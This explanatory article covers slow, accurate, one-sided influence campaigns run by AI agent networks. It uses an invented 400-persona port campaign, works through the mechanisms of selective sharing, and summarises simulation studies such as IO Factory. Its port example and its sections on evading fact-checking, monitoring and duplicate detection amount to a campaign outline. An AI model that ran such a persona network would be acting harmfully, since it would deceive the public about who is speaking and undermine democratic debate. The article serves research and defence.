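# Slow, truthful, high-volume influence campaigns run by autonomous AI agents

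## What is a slow, truthful influence campaign run by AI agents?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or why. In the slow, truthful variety, AI agents run many invented identities for months or years. Their posts about the disputed subject are accurate but all favour one side, and no single post needs a large audience. The components of such a campaign exist, but the complete campaign is still mostly a prospect. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of agents are running influence operations at scale.

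### Background

Influence operations on social media post through personas, which are invented identities with a history and a style. In contrast, real people or groups run organic accounts to speak for themselves. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers and platforms had documented hundreds of foreign and domestic operations by early 2023.

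Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, coined the usual name for such networks, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). It means accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. The rules in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy apply "agnostic of content or ideology", so investigators rely heavily on behavioral signals, meaning evidence from what accounts do (timing, links, devices, creation dates) rather than what they post. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a running total of at least 135 countries targeted by CIB networks. The networks came from 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14).

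Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, are now routine in this work. Every CIB network that Meta described in that report used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. An autonomous AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, but it expected to have to prepare for them.

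Where the model runs also affects how easy it is to catch its user. A company that hosts a model can examine customers' requests and cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see the requests.

### True material that misleads

The common vocabulary for bad information, which sorts it by falseness and intent, comes from a framework that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe. The Council's *Information Disorder* page defines misinformation as false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. The framework also includes malinformation, which is genuine information that people share to cause harm, often by making something private public. *The Age of Information Disorder* gives the example of the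 leak of Hillary Clinton's emails during the 2016 US presidential election.

Malinformation in that sense is a poor fit for a truthful campaign, which can rely entirely on newspaper reports and public records. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Information Disorder* (2022) has a looser definition that fits better, covering factual material that someone uses out of context to mislead. But this definition also judges items individually. Each post in a truthful campaign may be fair in its own context, while hundreds of them together give a lopsided picture. Passing on only the true facts that favour one conclusion is called selective sharing.

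Other definitions do not require a false statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines deception in its glossary as influence that works by "systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal", which someone can do with accurate sentences. Schroeder and colleagues explain that the European Union's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference likewise depends on intentional, coordinated patterns of behaviour and not solely on whether the content is true. They treat this concept as covering only part of the field because it leaves out purely domestic operations.

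### An invented example: the port

A hidden sponsor wants the people of a coastal region to reject a planned port. The sponsor might be a rival harbour, a landowner or a foreign government. It has AI agents run 400 personas that pose as local residents.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Personas | 400 |
| Duration | 540 days |
| Posts per persona per day | 3 |
| Total posts | 648,000 |
| Share of posts that concern the port | 4% |
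| Posts that concern the port | 25,920 |
| Share of organic accounts' posts that mention the port | 2% |

The other 622,080 posts are about football, the weather, bus times and whatever else people in the region discuss, which makes the personas look like ordinary residents. A single persona publishes 1,620 posts in eighteen months, and about 65 of them concern the port, or one every eight days. To a follower, it looks like a neighbour who brings the subject up now and then. An organic account with the same output would mention the port about 32 times, so the persona seems more interested in it than average, but not obsessed. The whole network publishes 48 posts about the port every day.

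Each of those posts is accurate and unfavourable. One gives the cost of dredging, another quotes the lorry traffic forecast from the planning documents, and a third links to a newspaper interview with a worried fisherman. The planning documents also contain a forecast of new jobs, which no persona ever mentions.

The campaign deceives readers about who is speaking and how many people are speaking, and it misleads them by leaving things out. It is not strictly truthful, because a persona that complains about traffic on its own street is making a false statement about itself. "Truthful" describes only what the personas say about the port. Readers see up to 400 residents who seem to have reached the same view independently, but a single sponsor is behind them all. Synthetic consensus is this false impression that many independent people agree, created by accounts under one control.

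The omissions are harder to condemn, because honest campaigners also leave things out. A real residents' association that opposed the port would publicise the lorries and not mention the jobs, and nobody would call that an influence operation. Its members are open about being opponents, so readers can allow for their bias. The agents' omissions are misleading because their false personas look like a cross-section of the region, and readers would expect a cross-section to mention some good news about the port if there were any.

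Goldstein and colleagues analyse influence operations using a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors who run a campaign, their deceptive behavior, and the content they spread. In the port campaign, almost everything objectionable is in the actors and their behavior. An inspector who checked only the content of the 25,920 posts, one post at a time, would find nothing wrong.

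### Four features and the defences they weaken

The port campaign spreads many true items, each reaching few people, over a long period and with little human direction. None of these features is new by itself, but together they weaken several familiar defences at once.

Fact-checking is the clearest example. Fact-checkers compare a claim with the evidence and publish a verdict, which a platform can then attach to the post. They would rate the claim about the dredging cost "true". They could add the missing jobs forecast as context, but most short posts leave out at least as much, and there are thousands of them. The posts need to be checked as a collection, but no fact-checker receives them that way.

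Monitoring of viral content misses the campaign because each post reaches few people. Nobody can review everything on a large platform, so it makes sense to look hardest at what spreads furthest. Meta, for instance, publishes a quarterly report on the most widely distributed content on Facebook. If each post about the port drew 50 views, the campaign would collect almost 1.3 million views on the subject, but none of its posts would come close to appearing in such a report. However, a campaign that few people notice may also persuade few people, and whether slow exposure of this kind changes opinions is a separate and difficult question.

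Duplicate detection has been one of the more productive ways to find influence campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues noted that investigators have often discovered campaigns through copied and pasted text, and predicted that language models would remove this clue by wording every message afresh. Platforms also act on copying automatically. Under its *Inauthentic sharing* rule, Meta reduces the distribution of posts when many seemingly separate accounts push the same content at high rates. The port campaign doesn't fit that description, because its wording varies and eighteen months is long enough to spread the posts so thinly that no burst occurs. But a long campaign can also help investigators, since every extra month adds to the record of what the 400 accounts did, and a pattern too faint to see in a week may be visible in a year.

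The cost of labour used to protect the public from campaigns like this, though nobody designed it as a defence. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the old choice between bots, which were repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators, who were more plausible but slow, expensive and difficult to scale. The port campaign needs 1,200 posts a day. If a person took five minutes over each, that would be 100 hours of writing daily, or twelve to thirteen full shifts, weekends included, for a year and a half. The staff would also have to keep track of personal details for 400 personas, such as which one has a daughter at the local school. Agents with memory could do much of this work, and they might be affordable for a sponsor that could never have paid the staff.

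A campaign can still be expensive when the writing is cheap, because getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also found limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. A lack of local knowledge is another obstacle. Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying strategic judgement, credibility and access to accounts while models supply scale and variation.

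When these defences weaken, the remaining problem is that campaigns are hard to detect one account at a time. Olejnik and colleagues describe campaigns whose accounts look unconnected individually but are coordinated across the system. A moderator who opens one persona's page sees what looks like a resident with opinions. Any evidence would come from comparing accounts with each other and over time, and outside researchers often lack the data to do this.

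### Malicious AI swarms

The best-known description of the wider threat appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. It maintains persistent identities and memory.
2. It coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content.
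3. It adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses.
4. It operates with minimal human oversight.
5. It can deploy across platforms.

The article contrasts this with classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), which uses repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to make content look more popular than it is. Its main example is the 2016 Twitter operation of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article uses the case to illustrate how cost and pace constrain human operators, though it does not attribute the outcome entirely to technical shortcomings.

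The port campaign has the persistent identities, coordination and minimal oversight of a swarm, but it must also meet the rest of the definition to count as one. If the agents worked through a fixed calendar of anti-port facts on one platform and ignored every reply, they would not be a swarm, though the campaign could still be slow, truthful and deceptive. Agents in a swarm would shift their effort towards the lorries if posts about them drew more sympathy than posts about the dredging.

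In their October 2026 follow-up, Schroeder and colleagues treat these properties as matters of degree and rank AI-enabled operations by level. At the lowest level, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. Next come coordinated synthetic personas, which are accounts with distinct identities under substantial human direction. In adaptive multi-agent campaigning, the agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the top are swarms that revise their own intermediate goals, a level Schroeder and colleagues regard as speculative. The port campaign counts as coordinated synthetic personas if staff direct the accounts, and as adaptive campaigning if the agents themselves adjust messages and targets in response to engagement. A high volume of AI-written political posts is not enough to make a campaign a swarm.

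The *Science* article mainly warns about fabricated consensus and falsehood. It cites evidence that language models can cheaply produce falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans, and it describes networks that flood the web with fabricated stories so that future models will absorb them. The Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, describes the central risk as "not only false content, but synthetic consensus". The argument about consensus applies fully to the narrower case of a campaign built from true statements, since 400 personas can fake agreement about an accurate traffic forecast as easily as about an invented one. The evidence about convincing falsehoods does not apply, and a sponsor who stops lying loses whatever extra persuasive force the lies would have had.

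## How can a set of true statements mislead?

People form a view of a proposed port, for example, from only the facts that happen to reach them. True statements mislead when those facts give a different impression than the full set would, and the reader doesn't notice. This can happen through selection, missing context, repetition, framing and sources that falsely appear independent, and a campaign can combine all of them.

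### Five mechanisms

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to select which ones to share. The personas in the port example pass on the lorry forecast but not the jobs forecast, and the wording of their posts doesn't reveal the omission. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) draws on 26,464 sentences to define 38 types of bias that a reader can look for in a single sentence. Such a list helps with loaded wording but not with missing facts, so software that looks for cherry-picking needs some record of what the posts left out.

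Even a single true statement can mislead if it leaves out context. A persona might post that the port will bring 500 more lorries a day. The figure is correct, but it sounds less alarming to someone who knows that 20,000 vehicles already use the coast road each day, so traffic would grow by 2.5%.

Repetition can make a rare event seem common. Suppose that lorries serving the region's existing harbours have caused nine serious accidents in ten years. If two of the campaign's 48 daily posts about the port each mention one of these accidents, the network publishes 1,080 mentions in eighteen months, or 120 for each accident. People tend to judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The campaign's posting schedule determines how many examples readers see, so they may overestimate how often these accidents happen.

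Framing changes the impression a fact leaves without changing the fact. "The dredging will cloud the water for two years, but it is legal" sounds more reassuring than "The dredging is legal, but it will cloud the water for two years", though both contain the same information. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of sentences to introduce what it calls covert political bias. It lists 38 techniques and argues that each is defensible on its own and that the bias shows only in aggregate.

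Language models already slant their wording. Phan and colleagues gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model compare the framing of the answers. The most even-handed existing model scored 47.4% for consistency, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. A sponsor may therefore get slanted wording without asking for it, though not always in the direction the sponsor wants. The test needs both answers, so it can't be used on the port campaign's posts, because the personas never write the matching post in favour.

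False independence makes one source look like many. Readers give a problem more weight when 30 residents report it than when one does, because 30 people are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. That inference fails if all 30 took the claim from one newspaper interview, or if one sponsor wrote all 30 reports.

### How far 20 true reports can move a reader

A simple calculation shows roughly how strong these effects could be. Suppose people agree on what would make the port good for the region, so that the question has a right answer. If the port is good, 60% of honest reports are favourable, and if it is bad, 40% are. The port is in fact good, but a reader with no prior opinion sees 20 true reports that are all unfavourable.

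Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. For each unfavourable report, the reader multiplies the odds that the port is bad by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of such a report if the port is bad divided by its probability if the port is good, which here is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A single report is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply, so many reports together can amount to strong evidence.

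| Unfavourable reports seen | Odds that the port is bad | Belief that the port is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The reader has done the arithmetic correctly but is now almost certain of something false, because the multiplication is valid only for a random sample of independent reports.

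A random sample of 100 honest reports on a good port would instead contain about 60 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones. The unfavourable reports would cancel 40 of the favourable ones, leaving a surplus of 20, and a reader who saw all 100 would put the odds at 3,325 to 1 that the port is good. The same body of evidence can therefore make a reader nearly certain that the port is good or that it is bad, depending on who chooses which reports the reader sees.

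Whether the posts are independent matters just as much. If all 20 repeat a single report in different words, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 only once and stop at 60%.

### A propagandist who never lies

In practice, readers also receive honest evidence while a campaign is running. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this situation to study how the tobacco industry responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. The industry also paid for studies and published only the results that helped it. Weatherall and colleagues call this second practice biased production, to distinguish it from selective sharing of other people's work.

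In the model, scientists compare two options, which could be two medical treatments. Option A works 50% of the time, and everybody knows this. Option B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. They start with random degrees of belief in B. Each round then has four steps:

1. Scientists who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
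2. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and all of them revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. Policy makers, who run no tests and begin with less than 50% belief in B, revise their beliefs using the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist, who can see every result, sends the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A. The policy makers treat these as ordinary evidence.

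The simulation ends when all the scientists prefer A or all are more than 99% sure that B is better. Weatherall and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each combination of settings and examined the runs in which the scientists correctly settled on B. Under many settings, the policy makers in those runs became nearly certain that A was better. Nobody had falsified a result or done bad science, and the propagandist had no influence on the scientists.

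Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in B changes each round according to

*B*(next round) = *Y*(propagandist) × *Y*(scientists) × *B*(this round)

The scientists' factor is always above 1, because honest results favour B on average, and the propagandist's factor is always below 1. If the product of the two factors is below 1, the policy maker drifts towards the false belief.

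Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times a round, and B's true success rate is 55%. By chance, about 26% of these experiments produce fewer than five successes, which gives the propagandist about five genuine but misleading results every round. A policy maker who follows Bayes' rule then has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists for their evidence to outweigh the propagandist's on average. If each scientist tries B 100 times instead, only about 13% of experiments are misleading, and hearing from two scientists is enough.

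The propagandist does best under four conditions:

- The two options are close in quality, so misleading results are common.
- Each study is small.
- Many scientists work on the problem.
- Each policy maker listens to few of them.

Having more scientists at work can help the propagandist. If a policy maker has time to hear from only three scientists, the work of another hundred reaches her only through the propagandist, who passes on the misleading part.

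If a propagandist is already persuading policy makers, a longer scientific debate helps the propagandist by giving them more rounds in which to share misleading results. If the honest evidence is stronger, the extra time helps policy makers learn the truth. By the same logic, an eighteen-month campaign benefits from its length only if its selected facts outweigh what readers learn elsewhere.

Repetition also contributes, because a policy maker may receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist, and the model counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues chose this deliberately to capture how repeated evidence gains influence. When they removed the double counting, the overall pattern remained but the propagandist was weaker. In the example with 20 scientists and ten trials each, a policy maker who recognised the duplicates would need to listen to nine scientists instead of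 16.

Selective sharing often works better than biased production, even though biased production gives the propagandist more control. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials of B would do best to run each trial as a separate study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. A single large study would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish. But the trials cost money, and readers may dismiss the studies once they learn who paid. Extra scientists also weaken biased production, since they add honest evidence but give the propagandist no new material.

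A propagandist who shares other people's results pays almost nothing for them and benefits from the credibility of independent researchers. Fabricating results risks exposure, and a propagandist has little reason to take that risk when the evidence is already mixed. Sharing real results has less of an advantage when the question is easy or the studies are large, because there are then few misleading results to share.

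Giving both sides equal space can also mislead, because it misrepresents the evidence whenever the evidence favors one side. In another version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side every round. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The model describes idealised people, and Weatherall and colleagues accept that it cannot establish what happened with tobacco, for which they rely on historical research. It also depends on policy makers never allowing for the propagandist selecting evidence, and real audiences are sometimes more suspicious.

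### Why hidden control defeats scepticism

A reader who knows that an opponent of the port picked the 20 unfavourable reports from a pool of 100 should barely move from 50%. Even if the port is good, a pool of 100 honest reports will contain at least 20 unfavourable ones more than 99.99% of the time, so finding 20 is almost no evidence against the port.

Economists developed this reasoning into disclosure theory. In *Good news and bad news*, Milgrom (1981) modelled buyers who expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Suppose firms can reveal or hide their quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, but cannot lie about it. Firms with a 5 reveal it, because silence would group them with worse firms. Buyers then know that a silent firm has at most a 4, so firms with a 4 reveal it too. This continues down the scale until only firms with a 1 gain nothing by revealing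 their quality, and buyers correctly infer that a silent firm has a 1.

This result can hold even when the sender does research in secret. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models such a sender, who has limited room to misreport the findings. In the model, a fully sceptical audience still learns everything the sender discovered.

If a rival harbour ran the port campaign under its own name, readers could take its silence about jobs as a sign that the jobs forecast was good. They can infer much less when a neighbour doesn't mention jobs, because most residents haven't read the planning documents and those who have may post about whatever interests them. To be suspicious of an omission, readers need to know that the speaker has a stake in the outcome and probably has the missing information, and the false personas hide both facts. Splitting the posts among 400 accounts also hides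 how selective the campaign is.

Readers might still grow suspicious of evidence that is too uniform. Even a bad port would produce 20 unfavourable reports in a row only about once in 27,000 times. A reader who began with a 1% suspicion that someone was secretly selecting the reports should conclude that selection is by far the more likely explanation, and should stay close to 50% on whether the port is bad.

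However, people on social media see a campaign's posts mixed with honest ones. Suppose a reader sees 20 honest reports about the good port, 12 of them favourable, along with the campaign's 20 unfavourable reports. With 12 favourable reports and 28 unfavourable ones, a trusting reader would be 99.8% sure that the port is bad. A bad port would produce a split at least this negative about one time in eight, so the mixture looks like ordinary evidence.

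People are also less sceptical than the theory predicts when the speaker's interest is obvious. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory with 324 participants who played a simple game 45 times. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones.

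Senders whose number was 4 or 5 revealed it about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence was their most profitable choice because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high. Many participants who shrewdly withheld numbers as senders didn't see through the same tactic when they were receivers.

Behaviour eventually matched the theory when participants learned the true number after every round. Late in the session, some participants received general statistics about how often senders disclosed each number, but these did not have the same effect. Residents deciding about a port get no such training, because they face the decision once and nobody shows them afterwards which facts each account left out.

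### Misleading with the truth in conversation

Psychologists have studied a close relative of selective sharing called paltering, which is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested it in a face-to-face negotiation with 80 students who played the sellers of a piece of land. The land was worth far more for commercial development. The buyers were trained assistants who always intended to develop it commercially. When the sellers asked about such plans, some buyers admitted them, some lied, and others paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

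| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant, so the true but evasive answer did about as much damage as a lie. This was despite the fact that the sellers knew the buyer wanted a low price and so had good reason to notice the evasion.

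Once the sellers learned the buyers' real plan, they rated the honesty of palterers, who had misled them with true statements, at 3.0 out of 7. They rated liars at 2.3 and truthful buyers at 6.0. A sponsor behind false personas will be judged this way only if somebody traces the personas back to it.

One co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced questions about data in her other papers, so it matters who ran this experiment. On *Living #49*, the Many Co-Authors page where the paper's authors describe where their data came from, three of the other four say that Gino did not collect the experiment's data, and the fourth does not know. The same three say that she helped collect the data for a separate survey, in which 52% of 184 executives admitted to paltering in at least some negotiations, so that figure deserves less weight.

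### True vaccine stories on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) examined true but misleading material across a whole platform. The study compared two groups of links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated in the United States from January to March 2021. Fact-checkers had flagged the first group as false, out of context or partly false. The second group was vaccine-sceptical content that they had not flagged. Much of it was accurate reporting by mainstream newspapers that implied the vaccines might be dangerous.

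Allen and colleagues define impact as exposure combined with persuasive effect, and they measured the two separately. They measured persuasion in two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 debunked items, and seeing a debunked item lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. The consistent predictor of an article's effect was how strongly its headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once they accounted for this, whether an article was false made no significant further difference.

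In Facebook's own data on 13,206 links, flagged links had 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views that vaccine links received. A single *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The death was real, but millions of people were being vaccinated and some would have died in any two-week period anyway, so the story meant little without a comparison with the normal death rate.

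The study combined the two measurements to estimate how much each kind of link lowered vaccination intentions. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the estimates as 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user for unflagged vaccine-sceptical links and 0.05 points for flagged links. The first figure is 45.6 times the second, which rounds to the widely quoted 46.

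Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the smaller number, the published effect of 0.05 points. Dividing 8.7 million views among 233 million American users gives 0.037 views per user, and at 1.5 points per view the effect is 0.056 points. Because such a small number is sensitive to rounding, the ratio's rough size matters more than its exact value. *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (Allen, 2024) puts the ratio at about 50.

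Flagged links had the larger effect per view, so the ratio does not mean that a true story was 46 times as persuasive as a false one. To have 46 times the total effect, the unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

The total effect is less certain than the difference in exposure. Allen and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do shortly after seeing one item, then extrapolated to months of real browsing. Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that one exposure to true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health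 Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. These findings don't rule out the Facebook estimate, since an experiment can easily miss an effect of one or two points that would still matter across 233 million people. The Facebook data also covered only links, so the estimate leaves out any effect of photos, videos and text posts.

Newspapers published the vaccine stories openly, not as part of an influence operation, and a few articles drew the largest audiences. The estimate therefore doesn't apply directly to thousands of posts that few people see.

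## How much of such a campaign can AI agents run without people?

In simulations, AI agents have carried out every stage of an influence campaign, from studying the audience to revising the message, after people set the goal. However, the main published tests were far shorter than eighteen months, and none required the agents to make only accurate statements. The audiences were also simulated, so the tests are better evidence of what agents can do than of how people would respond.

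### The operating loop

A campaign run by agents repeats five steps:

1. Read what people in the target community are discussing.
2. Choose which themes to push.
3. Post and reply as the personas.
4. Measure who saw the posts and how they reacted.
5. Adjust the themes or the personas' behaviour, and start again.

In the port campaign, agents might notice residents arguing about the road outside a school. Some personas would bring up the lorry forecast, and a week later the agents would check whether residents had begun to mention it too.

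In a long campaign, the agents have to keep every persona's story consistent for eighteen months. If personas contradicted themselves once in every 1,000 posts, the network would produce 648 contradictions that attentive readers could find. Memory is a known weakness of such systems. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) states that most simulated social agents carry context forward with methods that are often brittle, because they lose information that matters for later decisions.

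The agents also have to keep the accounts active and cope with removals. If a platform removed 2% of the personas each month, only about 278 of the 400 would remain after eighteen months. The agents would have to continue with fewer personas or use new accounts, which would lack the history that made the old ones convincing.

### Coordination among ten agents

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied how much instruction agents need before they work as a team. They simulated a small network modelled on X, in which ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each of three conditions three times:

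- **Shared goal:** each campaign agent knew the goal but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates:** each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- **Joint strategy:** every five rounds, the agents also reviewed their results and proposed tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
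| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links among campaign agents that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Agents that only knew who their teammates were became as tightly connected as agents with a joint strategy. They can watch which of their teammates' posts attract attention, then re-share or imitate those posts. One agent explained that it wanted to re-share a post because several teammates already had. A successful message can spread through the team this way without any discussion, because the agents can see what is working in the public feed.

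The joint strategy still helped in other ways, since names alone produced only about 60% of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users and less than half of the gain in overlap.

A shared goal was enough to produce much of the agents' coordination. Even without a list of their teammates' names, the agents gave 82% of their re-shares to teammates, compared with about 18% if they had re-shared other accounts' posts at random. They could presumably recognise friendly posts by the candidate and the hashtag.

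The agents may also have had more help than the headline result suggests. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave no explicit guidelines for coordination, but their appendix describes the version with teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The model wrote the content, but a random number generator helped determine which kinds of action each agent took.

The effect on ordinary users was modest. Sympathetic users picked up the hashtag quickly, opposed users took longer, and better coordination did not make the audience more diverse. Users who posted the hashtag also did not necessarily agree with it. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents.

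### A complete campaign in IO Factory

Olejnik and colleagues built IO Factory to simulate a whole campaign on a larger platform. A manager agent, which never posts, sends private guidance to 1,000 operator agents among 10,000 simulated users. The campaign moves through ten phases:

- The agents study the population, develop messages and establish their accounts.
- They publish material, relay it through other accounts, join wider conversations and amplify what is already circulating.
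- They pause while the material circulates, then the manager reviews progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. A final evaluation closes the run.

At each turn, an operator sees only part of the platform. The language model chooses from a list of permitted actions in one request and writes any text the action needs in another. A controller then checks the action against the simulation's rules.

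People still made the most important choices. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* explains that the team decided beforehand which opinion to change, in which direction and within what limits. The manager and operator agents then chose the individual actions, following campaign phases that the researchers had also laid out.

The main experiments used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. One campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers compared 13 runs of each campaign with 13 matched runs that had no operators or manager. They also completed a run with 100,000 simulated users and 10,000 operators to check that the system worked at that size.

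| Campaign target | Extra movement in the intended direction, on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 |

These numbers depend on a fixed rule for how simulated people change their minds. Whenever a user encounters a relevant post, the simulation calculates

change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

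A language model also scores the post on qualities such as persuasiveness, and the other values come from the simulation's settings and records. The researchers chose the update rate, and doubling it would roughly double the campaign's measured effect. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out the loop and get posts in front of simulated users, but it can't show how much real people's opinions would change. Olejnik and colleagues make the same distinction.

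The rule also gives more weight to reworded claims than to repeated posts, because it discounts a post only when the user has already seen that same post. If each repeat counted half as much as the one before, the fifth view of a post would have a sixteenth of the original weight, while five rewordings of the same claim would each count in full. The formula has no separate factor for whether a claim is true or what it leaves out, so it can't isolate the effect of selective sharing.

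Spreading messages across many sources may not be an advantage in itself, even with simulated users. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable benefit from doing so when total exposure stayed the same.

### When a language model plays the audience

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide how each simulated person reacted in networks of 1,000 agents. They varied the attackers' share of accounts from 0% to 45% and ran each setting five times. To measure belief change, they asked the model the same questions about a message before a simulated person saw any posts and at four later points.

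| Attackers' tactic | Topic | Ordinary users reached | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new message | Immigration | More than 80% when attackers held 30% of accounts | Rose only with many attackers |
| Amplify an existing message | China, Europe and the United States | Typically more than 80%, even with few attackers | Rose slightly more than it did without attackers |
| Reply against an existing message | Russia–Ukraine war | More than 90% in four of five runs with 4% attackers | Fell, though it rose without attackers |

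Amplification reached almost everybody but changed few beliefs. Replying to existing discussions seemed most effective, but each tactic was used on a different topic, which could explain some of the difference.

The attackers studied by Buitrago López and colleagues were less autonomous than those in IO Factory. Fixed programs controlled when the attackers acted, while a language model wrote their posts and analysed the discussion. People also chose the goal and the tactic, so the researchers call the setup hybrid rather than fully autonomous.

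He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, tested agents that did nothing but argue for a fixed position. They placed 80 of them among 200 simulated people, whose profiles came from real Reddit discussions, for 50 rounds. The share holding the agents' position at the end varied greatly by topic:

| Topic and agents' position | Without agents | With 80 agents |
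|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| In favour of Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. In a smaller test with 50 simulated people, however, a single agent whose posts everybody saw raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. The number of accounts may therefore matter less than how many people see their posts.

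The same study suggests that the agents' influence can persist after they leave if they stay long enough. When the 80 agents left after ten rounds, opposition to abortion finished only 1 percentage point above its level without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it finished 5.5 points above. The size of this lasting effect is uncertain, because He and colleagues describe the second result as equivalent to keeping the agents for all 50 rounds, but the main experiment on the same topic produced a difference of 12.5 points.

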